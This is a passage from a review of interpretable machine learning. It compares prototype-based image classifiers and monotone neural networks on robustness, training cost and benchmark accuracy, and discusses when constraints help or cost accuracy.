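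Janusz and colleagues also ran the spatial misalignment benchmark, which alters pixels outside a prototype's highlighted region. ProtoQuant's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.2% with ConvNeXt-Tiny and from 85.2% to 84.9% with a vision transformer. ProtoViT's fell from 85.4% to 82.8%, and InfoDisent's from 83.7% to 67.2%. Janusz and colleagues think ProtoQuant preserves the backbone's ability to ignore the background.

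The benchmark has no results for ordinary networks, which have no prototypes to attack, so it can't show whether prototypes make a network more or less robust. It also provides little evidence about natural changes, such as photographs from another camera or season. The closest evidence is from the compression experiment described earlier, in which ProtoPNet's accuracy fell to between 45% and 50% when compression no longer indicated the species. An ordinary network might have learned the same shortcut.

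### Training time and stability

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) reports that each pass through 6,000 cropped bird photographs took about 40 seconds on one desktop graphics card, regardless of the type of prototype. At that rate, a training run of 100 passes takes a little over an hour.

Finding good settings takes much longer. In the ProtoPNeXt searches, accuracy with cosine similarity stopped improving after less than 50 hours of computing on two backbones and less than 100 on the others. The networks in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* needed a similar search, which varied settings such as the learning-rate schedule and kept the network with the best validation accuracy after projection.

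Ordinary networks are simpler to train. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) trains the whole network for 100 passes with one loss and one learning-rate schedule, without ProtoPNet's special loss terms or separate training stages.

Projection also makes it harder to know when to stop training, because it can lower accuracy early on, before the prototypes are close to real patches. A rule that stops as soon as accuracy fails to improve may therefore stop too soon. To avoid this, ProtoPNeXt tracks accuracy before and after each projection and stops only when neither has improved for three projections in a row.

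Accuracy varies much less between repeated runs with the same settings than between runs with different settings. For both ProtoPNet and ProtoQuant, the standard deviation across repeated runs is 0.1 to 0.3 points. Reporting only these small error bars may make the models seem more stable than they are, because anyone using a new collection must first find settings that work.

Freezing the backbone makes training faster. A pass through the bird photographs took ProtoQuant 11.5 seconds, compared with 22.0 when the backbone was also trained. A pass took 6 seconds for Zimmermann and colleagues' network, 40 for a similar network whose ResNet50 backbone was also trained, and 3 for the linear probe.

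### Monotone networks on the standard benchmarks

Researchers often compare monotone networks on five data sets. Liu and colleagues tested their certified networks on three of them, COMPAS (rearrest data), Blog Feedback and Loan Defaulter. The other two are Auto MPG, on cars' fuel economy, with 3 of its 7 inputs constrained, and Heart Disease, with 2 of 13.

The table gives Sartor and colleagues' results. The figures for COMPAS, loans and heart disease are percentage accuracy (higher is better), and those for blogs and fuel economy are errors (lower is better).

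| Method | COMPAS | Blog (root mean squared error) | Loans | Fuel economy (mean squared error) | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Certified networks (Liu and colleagues) | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 0.159 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1 |
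| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3 | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1 | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4 |
| Three activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0 |
| Three streams (Kim and Lee) | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88 ± 4 |
| Bounded slope (Nolte and colleagues) | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2 |
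| Activation chosen by sign (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1 |

The table ranks monotone methods but includes no unconstrained network, so it can't show how monotonicity affects accuracy. In the earlier comparisons with unconstrained models, Wang and Gupta found hardly any effect on accuracy in most of their experiments, while the monotone language model produced slightly worse summaries.

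Accuracy on the loan data barely differs, even between networks of very different sizes. The deep lattice network reached 65.1% with 29,949 parameters, and Runje and Shankaranarayana's network reached 65.3% with 177. Sartor and colleagues' network reached 65.4%, and the layer sizes they list imply roughly 1,800 parameters if the unconstrained inputs pass through their own layers first. Either a small network already captures what these inputs can predict, or the benchmark is too insensitive to reveal a better one.

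Auto MPG and Heart Disease have the opposite problem. They are very small, with 398 cars and 303 patients in the standard versions. If a fifth of the patients are in the test set, each one is worth about 1.6 points, so the lead of 94% over 90% amounts to two or three patients. The error bars in the table come from repeated runs with different starting weights, so they don't reflect chance differences in which patients were tested unless the runs also use different test sets.

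On fuel economy, the three best networks have overlapping error bars, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. Their typical error is about 2.7 miles per gallon, compared with 3.7 for the deep lattice network.

XGBoost builds a model from many small decision trees and can require its prediction to only rise, or only fall, as a chosen input increases. It did worse than every network on the blog and loan data sets, but beat two of them on COMPAS. Sartor and colleagues give no XGBoost results for the two smallest data sets. Boosted trees usually do well on tabular data of this kind, so concluding that monotone networks are better would require a comparison with equal tuning.

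In one small experiment, Sartor and colleagues compared monotonic networks with an unconstrained one on learning cos(x) + x, which rises in waves and flattens out at regular intervals. The unconstrained network learned it easily. A network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations could not, because it can represent only convex functions, and one with non-negative weights and sigmoid activations learned slowly. Their own monotonic network learned faster than either and almost caught up with the unconstrained one when its layers had 256 units. Enforcing monotonicity can thus make learning harder even when the true function is monotone.

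The gradients help explain why. With four hidden layers, the average gradient was 0.0019 for the sigmoid network and 3.54 for the ReLU network. With ten, the averages were 0.00099 and 3,311. The sigmoid network's small gradients make training slow, and the ReLU network's large ones make it unstable. For Sartor and colleagues' network, the average rose from 0.010 to 1.26.

### When a constraint improves accuracy

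A correct constraint can improve accuracy by preventing a model from fitting noise. Suppose the true risk of default is 10% for borrowers with one late payment and 12% for those with two. A lender has data on 50 borrowers of each kind. By chance, seven of the first group and four of the second defaulted, so the observed rates are 14% and 8%, the reverse of the true order. If the model cannot predict a lower risk for more late payments, the best fit is 11% for both groups. Each prediction is then 1 percentage point from the true risk instead of 4.

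This is an example of a general result. Let $r_i$ be the observed rate in group $i$, $n_i$ the group's size and $\mu_i$ the true rate, and let $m_i$ be the non-decreasing rates closest to the observed ones in squared error, weighted by group size. If the true rates never fall, then

$$\sum_i n_i\,(m_i-\mu_i)^2 \ \le\ \sum_i n_i\,(r_i-\mu_i)^2$$

The constrained rates are therefore at least as close to the truth overall as the observed rates, for any sample. A neural network doesn't have this guarantee, because training may not find the closest monotone function, but it can benefit from the constraint for the same reason.

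The benefit shrinks as the data grow. With 50 borrowers in each group, the observed rates are in the wrong order in about three samples out of ten. With 5,000 in each, this happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand, so the constraint almost never changes anything. The benefit may also not show up in measured accuracy. If the lender refuses only applicants with a predicted risk above 50%, correcting a predicted risk from 14% to 11% changes no decision.

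The harm from a wrong constraint doesn't shrink with more data. If the true rates were 20% and 10%, the constrained model would predict 15% for both groups and be wrong by 5 points for each, however many borrowers it learned from. A larger data set only makes it clearer that the constraint and the data conflict. But the data can be misleading for the decision at hand, as in the asthma example, so the designer can't simply remove every constraint that lowers accuracy.

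### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that choosing an interpretable model often means giving up no accuracy. *This Looks Better than That*, which she co-wrote, cites several prototype networks as matching or outperforming black boxes. ProtoQuant's results with DeiT-Small and Zimmermann and colleagues' sparse network also support this view. The joint searches with ProtoPNeXt indicate that prototype networks can get better prototype scores without losing accuracy. On COMPAS, very different monotone models reach almost the same accuracy, which fits Rudin's conjecture that many problems have a large set of almost equally accurate models.

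There is also substantial evidence that the constraints sometimes reduce accuracy. ProtoPNet lost up to 3.5 points in its designers' own comparison, PIP-Net lost 4.1 on birds with a modern backbone, and ProtoQuant lost accuracy on ImageNet with all three backbones. Some of the apparent wins over black boxes come from comparing a carefully tuned prototype network with an ordinary network that had no such tuning.

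The two sides also often measure different amounts of interpretability. ProtoQuant stays close to an ordinary network's accuracy partly because it keeps that network's entire backbone and changes only the final steps. A reader can follow those steps but still can't see how the backbone made two patches similar. Requiring more of the explanation can lower accuracy much further. Limiting ProtoQuant to ten prototypes per class lowered accuracy by 1.7 points even after further training, and the adversarial training that made ProtoPNet's matches harder to manipulate lowered it by about 20. But training prototypes to depend less on pixels outside their boxes didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

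With a good backbone and enough tuning, a prototype layer can reduce accuracy by between 0 and about 3 points. Nobody has shown that a network can match a black box's accuracy while also meeting all four premises of the prototype argument. In monotone networks, a correct constraint should reduce accuracy only slightly when the network is flexible and trains well, and it may improve accuracy when data are scarce. But many of the benchmark tasks constrain only a few inputs, so their results don't establish that a lender could constrain every input with as little loss of accuracy.
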